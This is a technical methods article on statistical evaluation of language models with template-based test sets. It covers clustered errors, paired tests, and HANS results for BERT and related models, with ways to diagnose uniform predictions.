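The designer doesn't need to know ρ. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of the similarity from the results. To compute one, the designer subtracts the overall accuracy from each item's score (1 or 0), adds up these differences within each cluster, and squares each cluster's sum. The standard error is the square root of the total of these squares, divided by the total number of items. It is larger when whole clusters succeed or fail together, because the differences within each cluster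 then add up instead of mostly cancelling out. On DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

In the six-class example, with each template as a cluster, the difference is much larger. A right answer is 1/3 above the overall accuracy and a wrong one is 2/3 below it, so the deviations sum to about 66.7 for each of the four successful templates and −133.3 for each of the two failing ones. The standard error is 19.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 from the ordinary formula. Six independent items would give the same 19.2 points, because ρ is 1.

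The interval around 67% would then run from 29% to 104%, but an error rate can't exceed 100%. Clustered standard errors rely on having many clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations with clustered questions and found that the clustered formula's intervals missed the true value too often. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate at all sizes. With six templates, reporting the six error rates without an interval for templates in general is more honest.

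### Words and templates as a sample

The psychologist Herbert Clark described the underlying mistake in 1973 and called it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells one of the illustrations. Suppose people are equally good at some task with nouns and with verbs. One experimenter picks a few nouns and verbs, tests many people and finds a significant advantage for nouns. Another picks different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both results may be repeatable, because some words are easier than others, but neither is evidence about nouns and verbs in general. Testing more people would make each experimenter more confident but wouldn't fix the problem, because the words would stay the same.

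Ball and colleagues then showed that the choice of words and phrasing affects a language model's accuracy even on a trivial task. They asked GPT-4 how often "mango" appears in a list of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach", and used 500 lists for each version of the task. GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 29.6% when the two words were "airedale" and "aspidistra", and rose to 76.2% when the fruit stayed the same but the question was reworded. The usual margin of error for 500 trials at 48.2% accuracy is about 4.4 points, far too small to explain either change. Ball and colleagues conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound on the real uncertainty.

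*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) builds the same idea into a statistical model. It treats items and prompt wordings as random draws from a larger population, so the results apply to items and prompts the researchers didn't use. It treats the language model being tested as fixed, because researchers usually want to know about that particular model.

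Accounting for differences between templates can change a study's conclusion. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics test with 100 templates made from school-level word problems, and 50 variants of each that change the names and numbers. The GSM-Symbolic paper reported that language models consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals, and concluded that the models don't really reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the same models. It gave each template its own baseline difficulty and estimated the uncertainty by drawing whole templates at random, with repeats, 2,000 times. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy.

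They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in half of those eight models. The variants and originals were poorly matched, as a template set would be if its neutral sentences were all longer than the rest. The other 12 models may still be slightly worse on the variants, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop reliably. The models were small and fairly old, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the result is more useful as a guide to analysing template tests than as evidence about current models.

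### Classes with no correct answers

Template tests often produce an error rate of exactly 100% or 0%. The ordinary standard error is then zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend using the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval instead, both of which standard software can compute. In their simulations, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions.

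When a model fails every item in a class, the rule of three gives a simpler approximate upper bound on its true success rate. If that rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. For a model that fails all 200 items in a class, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is therefore about 1.5%.

Again, this covers only items from the same template. For a claim about other templates of the same kind, n is closer to the number of templates. The approximation is too rough for such small numbers, but the exact formula still works. The upper limit is 95% after total failure on one template, which rules out almost nothing, and 26% after total failure on ten. This assumes that the ten are roughly a random sample of possible templates, which is seldom true when one designer wrote them all.

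### Comparing matched items

Matched classes allow a more precise comparison than two separate error rates. If the same doctor and office appear in a plain and a negated premise, the designer can compare the two answers pair by pair. Take an invented set of 200 pairs:

| | Negated premise right | Negated premise wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain premise right | 130 | 30 |
| Plain premise wrong | 10 | 30 |

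Accuracy is 80% on the plain premises and 70% on the negated ones. The 160 pairs with the same result on both versions don't show which version is harder, so McNemar's test uses only the other 40. These should split about evenly if negation made no difference, but the model got only the plain version right in 30 and only the negated version right in 10. The test statistic is (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Treating the two classes as unrelated samples would give about 0.02. Miller recommends the same pairing when two models answer the same questions, since the same questions tend to be hard for both.

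The test assumes that the pairs are independent, so with a single pair of templates it supports a conclusion about only those two templates. With many pairs of templates, the designer can compute one difference for each pair and analyse the differences.

Testing more classes also makes a false alarm more likely. If a designer runs 30 independent tests at the 5% level, each comparing a template class with its matched partner, and no pair truly differs, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Holm's method, which Długosz and colleagues used across their 20 models, keeps this probability at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its limit. With six tests, a smallest p-value of 0.004 passes because it is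 below 0.05/6, or 0.0083. If the next is 0.011, it fails because it is above 0.05/5, or 0.01.

This matters for a class with an 8% error rate among thirty classes that average 3%, especially if the designer noticed that class only after looking at the results. It matters little for a class where the model fails all 200 items.

### What to put in a results table

A results table should have one row per template class, and averages should come after these rows, not replace them. Each row needs:

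- the intended label, and an example item if there is room;
- the number of items, and the number of different verbs and wordings behind them;
- the count of each answer, including each kind of wrong answer;
- the error rate, with an interval and a note on whether it applies to this template or to a wider group;
- the share of human judges who agreed with the intended label;
- the number of responses that contained no usable answer.

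Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters, which in a template set are the templates, next to the number of questions. Publishing the model's answer to every item also helps, because nobody can run a paired or clustered analysis from two percentages. Tools such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, work from a table of items. If the model answered each item several times, the designer should average those answers first and count the item once, because repeated answers to one item are not independent either.

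Unusable answers need their own column because counting them as errors can badly distort an error rate. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, DeepSeek-R1 7B has an accuracy of 20.2% on yes/no questions, where guessing would achieve 50%. However, 61.5% of its responses were neither yes nor no, and the benchmark counts these as wrong. On the questions it did answer, its accuracy was about 52%, so the low score is not evidence that the model systematically gets the logic backwards.

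Leaving such responses out can also distort the error rate, since a model may fail to answer mainly on the hard items. Changing the output format can reduce their number. Qwen 3 4B gave unusable responses up to 96% of the time until the researchers restricted it to yes or no. Some answers are missing because a provider's content filter blocked the item. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis counted these items as errors, though on MNLI they made up at most 0.5% of the items in any condition. Listing unusable responses in a separate column lets readers compute the error rate with them counted as errors or left out, and see whether the conclusion changes.

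## The HANS test set and three syntactic shortcuts

The best-known template test set for NLI is HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. McCoy and colleagues released it in 2019, when BERT was one of the strongest models on MNLI. Much stronger models have since replaced the four they tested, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the set. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) used it to look for blind spots in a fine-tuned Llama model. HANS also has unusually detailed results, including scores for each template, human judgements and repeated training runs of one model.

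### Three nested rules

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI judge entailment by surface features of the two sentences. They defined three shortcuts, each of which predicts entailment under a different condition.

| Shortcut | Answers entailment if the hypothesis… | Premise where it fails | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
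| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A complete grammatical unit of the premise is always an unbroken stretch of it, and an unbroken stretch uses only words from the premise. The constituent shortcut is therefore a special case of the subsequence shortcut, which is a special case of lexical overlap. All three shortcuts give the wrong answer in the example of the sleeping artist. Only lexical overlap and subsequence apply to "the actor danced", because "the actor" belongs to the phrase starting with "near", so the three words don't form a unit. Only lexical overlap applies to the example of the doctor who was paid.

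McCoy and colleagues kept the three groups of items separate. No hypothesis in the overlap group is an unbroken stretch of its premise, and none in the subsequence group is a grammatical unit of its premise. A model that follows only the constituent rule would fail on the constituent items and might do well on the rest, while a model that follows the overlap rule would fail on all three groups. Failures on the constituent items could come from any of the three rules, so the overlap items are needed to detect the overlap rule, which is the broadest.

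There were two reasons to expect models to learn these shortcuts. In MNLI's training data, the pairs that fit each shortcut outnumber the exceptions by at least eight to one. Each shortcut also matches a way that models of the time represented sentences: as unordered words, as a sequence, or as a tree of phrases. McCoy and colleagues tested one model of each kind, along with BERT.

### How they built the set

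For each shortcut, HANS has five templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each of the 30 templates produces 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000. Some templates have several versions. For example, a modifier such as "near the judge" may attach to the subject in one version and to the object in another.

Some supporting templates closely match defeating ones. "The lawyer danced, and the judge supported the doctors" entails both of its clauses, but with "or" in place of "and" it entails neither. "Certainly" and "probably" form a similar contrast, as do "because" and "unless". Other templates have no such match. No entailed template in HANS corresponds to the subject-object swap, for instance, so researchers have to compare a model's answers to swaps with its answers to sentences that have a different structure.

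McCoy and colleagues also used only nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, and only verbs that appear often enough in each construction in MNLI's training data.

HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart. Suppose the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge." The pair is not an entailment, but it could be labeled either neutral or contradiction. Strictly, it is neutral, because the actor may have helped the judge too. By the looser standard of NLI data, it could count as a contradiction, because the premise suggests that the help went one way.

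### Results for four models

The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words and ignores their order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a parse tree, a diagram of the sentence's phrases. The table gives each model's accuracy in percent after training on MNLI. The last column is the plain average of the six HANS figures before it.

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
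|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

In the last column, all four models score close to what random guessing would produce. Random guessing would give the answer entailment about half of the time, but BERT gave it on about 97% of the entailed items and 88% of the others, or 93% of the whole set. BERT's score is near 50% because half of the items are labeled entailment.

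The differences between the models are small but make some sense. DA has no information about word order, so it could not have done well on the overlap items. ESIM has that information but apparently didn't use it. SPINN did slightly better than the others on the subsequence items, perhaps because its parse tree shows that those subsequences are not constituents. It also made more mistakes than the others on the constituent items where the premise does entail the hypothesis, which suggests that it was slightly less likely to treat a clause as true just because it appears in the premise.

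BERT's failures were uneven across the 15 templates whose correct label is non-entailment.

| Group | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% |
| Overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25% |
| Overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18% |
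| Overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Overlap | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
| Subsequence | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2% |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6% |
| Subsequence | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1% |
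| Subsequence | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0% |
| Subsequence | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10% |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50% |
| Constituent | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0% |
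| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1% |
| Constituent | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

BERT scored between 98% and 100% on 14 of the 15 entailed templates. It scored 77% on the other, which tested conjunction. For example, "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" entails "The secretaries saw the actors".

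Some words had little effect on BERT's answers in closely matched templates. It predicted entailment for 100% of the items with "and" and 99% of those with "or", and for 100% of the items with "certainly" and 92% of those with "probably". It distinguished better between verbs, predicting entailment for 99% of the items with verbs like "remember", which imply that the reported event happened, and 78% of those with verbs like "say", which don't.

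BERT's best result, 50% on clauses under words like "if" and "unless", looks less impressive because it scored 0% on the main clauses of such sentences. We can't tell from "The doctors will resign unless the authors see the students" whether the doctors resigned. BERT may have learned that a clause directly after "if" or "unless" is doubtful without learning that the word also makes the main clause conditional. The 50% is also an average over several such words, so BERT could have done much better with some than with others.

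BERT did worse on the subsequence items (4%) than on the constituent items (16%), which is odd because a model that follows the subsequence rule will get both wrong. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence sentences may be harder, or that a model can follow a broad rule but make exceptions for a few constructions.

### Separating ability from preference

We can use the signal detection measures to ask whether BERT distinguishes the two labels at all. In the overlap group it answered entailment on 95% of the items where this was right and 84% of those where it was wrong, so

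d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.84) = 1.64 − 0.99 = 0.65

c = −½ (1.64 + 0.99) = −1.32

The sensitivity is low but above zero, so word order and grammar had some influence on BERT's answers. The criterion shows a strong bias towards entailment. Both values come from what *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls the equal-variance formulas, which assume that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of item. On that assumption, moving the cut-off to the midpoint would raise BERT's accuracy on the overlap items from about 56% to 63%. Most of the shortfall would remain, so the bias towards entailment is only part of the problem.

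The same calculation changes the ranking of the templates. BERT scored higher on non-entailed conjunctions (39%) than on non-entailed relative clauses (18%), but its sensitivity was lower for conjunctions, at 0.46 compared with about 1.4 for the relative clause pair. It got 99% of the entailed relative clause items right, but answered entailment less often when a conjunction did entail the hypothesis. Its higher score on non-entailed conjunctions seems to come from answering entailment less often with conjunctions, rather than from distinguishing entailed from non-entailed items better.

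For passives there was no sensitivity to measure. BERT answered entailment on essentially every item, whether the hypothesis had the roles right or reversed.

### Whether HANS is simply hard

Low scores might only mean that the sentences are confusing, as some are. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", a reader first takes the doctors to be the people presented and then has to reinterpret the sentence. Psychologists have found that people make lasting mistakes with such sentences. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some participants in one experiment said that Jerry had played the violin.

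McCoy and colleagues also tested people on HANS. They divided it into 114 categories, one for each combination of template version and key word, took 20 items from each, and asked five crowd workers to judge each item. The 95 workers whose answers they kept were right 76% of the time, compared with the 92% that other researchers had measured for crowd workers on MNLI. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. So HANS is harder than MNLI for crowd workers, but its labels are clear to linguists.

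The workers' errors also had a different pattern from BERT's. The workers scored 75% on entailed items and 77% on the rest, which gives a sensitivity of 1.41 and a criterion of 0.03, or almost no preference for either label. Over all of HANS, BERT has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a criterion of −1.55. If difficulty alone explained the models' scores, we would expect errors on both labels, as with the workers.

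McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 workers for getting at least one of ten control items wrong, which weakens the human data. The workers they kept spent 8.9 seconds on each item, compared with 4.2 for those they excluded. The 76% therefore describes fairly careful workers, and it comes from an average of 2.4 judgements per item instead of the planned five.

Excluding workers who failed the controls may have contributed to the balance between the labels by removing those who answered "entailment" to everything, but it could not have hidden widespread use of the overlap rule. Five of the controls had identical premises and hypotheses. In the other five, the hypothesis negated the premise, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The doctor did not see the lawyer". Someone who always answered "entailment" would have failed the negated items, but someone who used the overlap rule would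 have passed all ten, since "did", "not" and "see" are missing from the premise. If the remaining workers had relied on that rule, they would have done much worse on the non-entailed items.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) raise a better version of the objection. They compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise.

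| Model | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | MNLI, entailed | MNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

BERT did not fail on the MNLI pairs, which suggests that high overlap alone is not enough to make it answer entailment. Joshi and colleagues point out that the non-entailed HANS items require knowledge of passives, words like "probably" and other things that are rare in MNLI. Part of the drop may come from those constructions, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of how much a model depends on overlap.

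This is a good reason not to describe BERT as following one simple rule everywhere. But the two sets also differ in that every HANS hypothesis uses only words from its premise, while the MNLI hypotheses may contain a few new ones. One new word, such as "never", can be enough to reveal the label, so a model could follow the strict overlap rule and still do well on many of these MNLI pairs. BERT is also capable of handling the sentences in HANS, since it scored 100% in all six groups after McCoy and colleagues added similar items to its training data.

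### One hundred training runs

The BERT scores that McCoy and colleagues first reported for these templates, from 0% on swaps to 50% on clauses under "if" or "unless", come from a single model fine-tuned on MNLI. They later studied 100 fine-tuning runs and found that almost any two models behaved alike on MNLI, agreeing on 93.1% of labels on average. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 development items and all were wrong on 526. On HANS, results for some templates varied widely between runs.

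| Template (not entailed) | Original run | Lowest of 100 | Mean | Highest of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0% | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase ("behind the manager") | 25% | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("who the tourists saw") | 18% | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | 39% | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Clause under "if" or "unless" | 50% | 14% | 41% | 70% |
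| Main clause beside "if" or "unless" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Clause after "or" | 1% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The original study reported 0% on both subject-object swaps and passives. All 100 models failed on passives, but some got most of the swaps right. So it is fair to say that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI fails on passives, but whether it fails on swaps depends on the run.

More items would not have revealed this. With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 19%, the usual 95% interval is about 2.5 points either way, while the standard deviation between runs is 17 points. The interval reflects uncertainty about one trained model's accuracy and doesn't include the variation from retraining.

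Variation between runs can also make comparisons between models misleading. Across the five non-entailed overlap templates, the 100 models scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The original run's 16% and a score of 40% are both ordinary results for BERT, so a new system that scored 40% would not necessarily be an improvement. Every run started from the same pretrained network, and McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pretraining as well would produce even more variation.

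In *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) checked whether other models and test sets have the same problem. They trained each model ten times on SNLI and MNLI together and reported the mean and standard deviation.

| Model | MNLI, matched | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.7 ± 0.2% | 62.3 ± 1.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.6 ± 0.2% | 72.4 ± 1.8% |
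| RoBERTa-base | 87.6 ± 0.1% | 72.5 ± 1.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 ± 0.2% | 75.9 ± 1.0% |

RoBERTa-large outperforms BERT-base on HANS by far more than the variation between runs, whereas BERT-large and RoBERTa-base are too close to rank. The standard deviations for HANS as a whole are small and mostly hide large differences between runs on a few templates. This is because half of the set consists of entailed items that nearly every run gets right, and nearly every run gets several other templates wrong.

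Zhou and colleagues traced the instability to items that succeed or fail together. If Cᵢ is 1 when a model gets item i right and 0 when it doesn't, the variance of its accuracy over N items is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i < j

The first term is the variation that would remain if each item changed independently from run to run. For BERT-base on HANS, that term would give a standard deviation of 0.10 points, but the actual standard deviation is 1.51. The variance is therefore about 230 times what independent items would produce, so accuracy on the 30,000 items is as unstable as accuracy on roughly 130 unrelated ones. On MNLI the two standard deviations are much closer, at 0.18 and 0.24. When Zhou and colleagues plotted the correlations between items, those from the same HANS template formed solid blocks.

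Choosing checkpoints more carefully did not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used 80% of HANS to pick the best checkpoint from each run and tested on the rest. BERT's mean rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation stayed at about 1.5 points. They recommend reporting results from several runs and both parts of the variance.

Even a mean over many runs can misrepresent the behavior of individual models. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) took the 100 BERT models and gradually blended the weights of one into those of another, measuring the blend's error on ordinary MNLI items as they went. The error stayed low between some models but rose sharply midway between others, and this divided the models into two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat sentences as unordered sets of words and failed on the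 overlap items. Those in the larger cluster relied more on grammar but were more likely to use the constituent shortcut. The division isn't perfectly sharp, since models near the boundary behave a little like both groups, but averaging across the clusters would still hide the difference between their weaknesses.

Later work suggests that such splits also occur in other models and tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found large differences between five fine-tuning runs on many standard language tasks, and no seed that was reliably better than the others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset the last layers of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near 0% because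 the models never learned the answer format, and another scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version learned the format in every run. A larger model may therefore be more consistent on a given skill, but confirming this requires training it repeatedly.

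## What it means when a model gives one answer to a whole class

All 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI answered entailment for almost every non-entailed passive in HANS. A uniform prediction like this (the same label for all or nearly all items in a template class) doesn't establish either that BERT doesn't understand passives or that it follows the word-overlap rule, though either could be true.

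### From a uniform answer to its cause

The model's answer stayed the same while the slot words changed, so the cause must be something all the items share. To test whether a particular shared feature is the cause, the designer needs other items that lack it.

This argument has two limits. The slot words may have changed the model's scores without changing which label scored highest. The words in a list may also share a property. If every noun names a profession, the result may not hold for other nouns.

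Among other things, the items in a class share a sentence pattern, its fixed words, the correct relation between the two sentences, the prompt, and the code that turns the model's output into a label. So when a model gives every item in a class the same label, there are at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | Expected pattern in the matched classes | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|
| General answer bias | X everywhere, even on unrelated templates | Add unrelated items with other labels; recentre the scores |
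| Shortcut triggered by a shared feature, such as full word overlap | X in every class with that feature, whatever the correct label | Remove the feature but keep the label |
| One fixed word, such as "not" | X wherever the word appears | Replace the word with a paraphrase |
| Wrong intended label | Correct answers in the other classes | Collect new human judgements |
| Parsing or label-mapping error | Two labels exchanged in every class, or one label missing everywhere | Read the raw output; run a few obvious items |
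| Correct inference | The intended label in every class | Add classes on which known shortcuts fail |

### Separating the explanations with real classes

*Trusting RoBERTa over BERT* describes a template set, CheckListNLI, in which several groups of classes are matched closely enough to compare these explanations. In one group, the premise is "Margaret and Robert are from America and Russia respectively." The table gives the accuracy of BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and RoBERTa, all fine-tuned on MNLI.

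| Hypothesis | Intended label | BERT | DistilBERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret is from America. | Entailment | 57.1% | 59.2% | 100% |
| Margaret is from Russia. | Contradiction | 46.0% | 39.3% | 49.5% |
| Margaret is not from Russia. | Entailment | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Margaret is not from America. | Contradiction | 100% | 100% | 100% |

RoBERTa's results on the last two classes fit a model that answers contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "not". A general preference for contradiction can't explain them, because RoBERTa answered entailment on every item in the first class, which also shows that the code reads entailment correctly. The 100% in the last row is poor evidence of inference, since RoBERTa also answered contradiction where that was wrong.

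This doesn't separate the effect of the word "not" from that of negative meaning in general. Replacing the third hypothesis with "Margaret comes from a country other than Russia" would separate the two. If RoBERTa then answered entailment, the word "not" would be the likely trigger.

In another group, rewording had a large effect on BERT. The premises give two people's years of birth, as in "Grace was born in 2004 and Susan was born in 1998."

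| Wording of the hypothesis | Intended label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "born before" or "born after" | Entailment | 2.7% | 95.6% |
| "born before" or "born after" | Contradiction | 95.8% | 0% |
| "born earlier than" or "born later than" | Entailment | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| "born earlier than" or "born later than" | Contradiction | 0.2% | 0% |

With "before" and "after", BERT seems to answer contradiction almost every time, and with "earlier than" and "later than" it seems to switch to entailment. A designer who used only one wording would have reported a strong bias towards one label or the other. RoBERTa leans towards entailment with both wordings, so these words don't explain its errors. The high word overlap or the shared phrase "was born" might explain them.

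A wrong or debatable label can produce an equally extreme result. CheckListNLI includes one template twice, with different intended labels. The premise is "Some of the balls are purple in colour" and the hypothesis is "All of the balls are purple in colour." All three models predict contradiction both times, so they score 100% when the intended label is contradiction (the conversational reading) and 0% when it is neutral (the strict reading).

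Scoring a template under two labels can also reveal answers that fit neither label. In another duplicated template, silverware and a plate lie on a table, Barbara asks for the plate, and the hypothesis is that she also asked for the silverware. BERT scored 0% when the label was contradiction and 33.8% when it was neutral, so it must have answered entailment about two thirds of the time, which no reasonable reading supports. RoBERTa answered neutral 99.8% of the time, so it followed the strict reading here but the conversational one for "some" and "all".

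Accuracy alone may not show which label a model chose. One template starts with someone who faces east and turns around. RoBERTa scores 0% when the hypothesis gives the correct new direction (entailment) and 0.4% when it gives a wrong one (contradiction). It may have almost always answered neutral, or it may have swapped entailment and contradiction. A swap would suggest that a script numbers the labels in a different order from the model. That is unlikely here because RoBERTa scores 100% on other entailment and contradiction classes, but a table of its answers would have shown which labels it chose.

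Parsing errors can be subtler in models that write their answers. Guo and Yuan (2026) found in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* that some models produce the label "toxic" in two pieces, "to" and "xic". A script that compares only the first piece with the label would reject every correct "toxic" answer, and the model would seem to fail the whole class.

### Empty inputs and reversed sentences

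*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced the idea of estimating answer bias from an input with no content, such as "N/A" or an empty string. In one example with the labels positive and negative, the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive.

The method is risky for NLI. In *Batch Calibration* (2023), Zhou, Wan and colleagues found that putting "N/A" in both text slots of an entailment task pushed a language model towards entailment, which they attribute to the two texts being identical. The input was meant to test for general bias, but it probably triggered a word-overlap shortcut. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) instead uses random words from the test data and averages over several draws. This also failed on the entailment task in *Batch Calibration*, perhaps because the model found accidental connections between the random words.

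For a template class, deleting the premise and keeping the real hypothesis is often more useful. The correct label for "Margaret is not from Russia" is then neutral. If RoBERTa still answers contradiction, the hypothesis alone is enough to trigger that answer. If the answer changes to neutral, that suggests the trigger involves both sentences, though the empty premise could also affect the answer because it is unlike anything in MNLI.

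Designers can also reverse the premise and hypothesis. A contradiction stays a contradiction, but an entailment usually stops being one, and a neutral pair may become an entailment. For example, the premise "There are animals outdoors" is neutral with respect to the hypothesis "Two dogs are running through a field," but the second sentence entails the first.

In *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, Wang, Sun and Xing (2018) swapped the premise and hypothesis and tested six models that predate BERT. InferSent's accuracy on contradictions fell from 85.9% to 68.2%, which suggests that some of its correct answers depended on which sentence contained certain words. It labelled only 8.7% of the reversed entailment pairs as entailment, as one would hope. A model trained with extra logical rules labelled 86.0% of them as entailment, about the same as before the reversal, so it seems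 to have largely ignored the direction of the inference.

Swapping the premise and hypothesis is most useful when it removes the suspected trigger. For example, HANS pairs the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" with the hypothesis "The actor danced." After the two are reversed, the hypothesis contains "doctor" and "near", which are missing from the premise, so the word-overlap rule no longer predicts entailment, but a general preference for entailment still does. If the original pair swaps subject and object, reversing it only produces another such swap, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

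### Looking at the scores behind the answers

Two models can give identical answers for different reasons. For a test with two labels, the log-odds of entailment for an item x are

s(x) = log [P(entailment | x) / P(non-entailment | x)]

A model answers entailment when s(x) is above zero. Two invented models answer entailment on every item in two matched classes of equal size.

| | Average s, entailed class | Average s, non-entailed class | After subtracting the overall average |
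|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.0 | 1.0 | +1.5 and −1.5 |
| Model B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 and 0 |

If the items in each class score close to their class average, recentring makes model A right on nearly all of them. Its scores reflected the difference between the classes, but a bias towards entailment hid this. Model B's scores don't reflect that difference, so recentring can't help.

Guo and Yuan found both kinds of case in five language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, on sentiment and safety tasks with two labels. In 45 of the 86 combinations of model and label words they studied, the model gave mostly one label whatever the sentence. Subtracting the average score restored the balance between the labels in all 45 cases but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the adjusted scores contained no information about the sentences.

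Recentring on the matched classes can't distinguish a general answer bias from a shortcut that all of those classes trigger, because both raise the entailment score on every item. To tell them apart, a designer can instead subtract the average score on ordinary NLI items with balanced labels. If this fixes the errors, a general bias is the likely cause, but if only the average from the matched classes works, the preference is probably specific to that kind of sentence.

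Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, give a reason to be cautious about the second conclusion. They calculated corrections on small balanced samples from ten datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, and tested each on other datasets with the same number of answer options. Only 22% of these transfers kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. A correction from MNLI might therefore fail on a template set even when the model does prefer one label, because the size of that preference varies between datasets.

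### Two thought experiments

Suppose the premise is "Ricardo and Angelique are colleagues. He is a minister and she is a model." The hypothesis is "Ricardo is a minister" in an entailment class and "Ricardo is a model" in a matched non-entailment class. An NLI model scores 100% on the first class and 0% on the second.

If the labels and code are correct, the model's answers didn't depend on whose profession the hypothesis names. Its 100% deserves no credit, since it would have answered entailment anyway. A general preference for entailment and the word-overlap rule both predict exactly these two scores. Testing another thousand items like these wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same answer on every item.

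A third class of hypotheses, such as "Ricardo is a farmer", would help distinguish a general preference for entailment from the word-overlap rule. These hypotheses introduce a profession that the premise doesn't mention. A general preference would still produce an entailment answer, but the word-overlap rule would not predict one.

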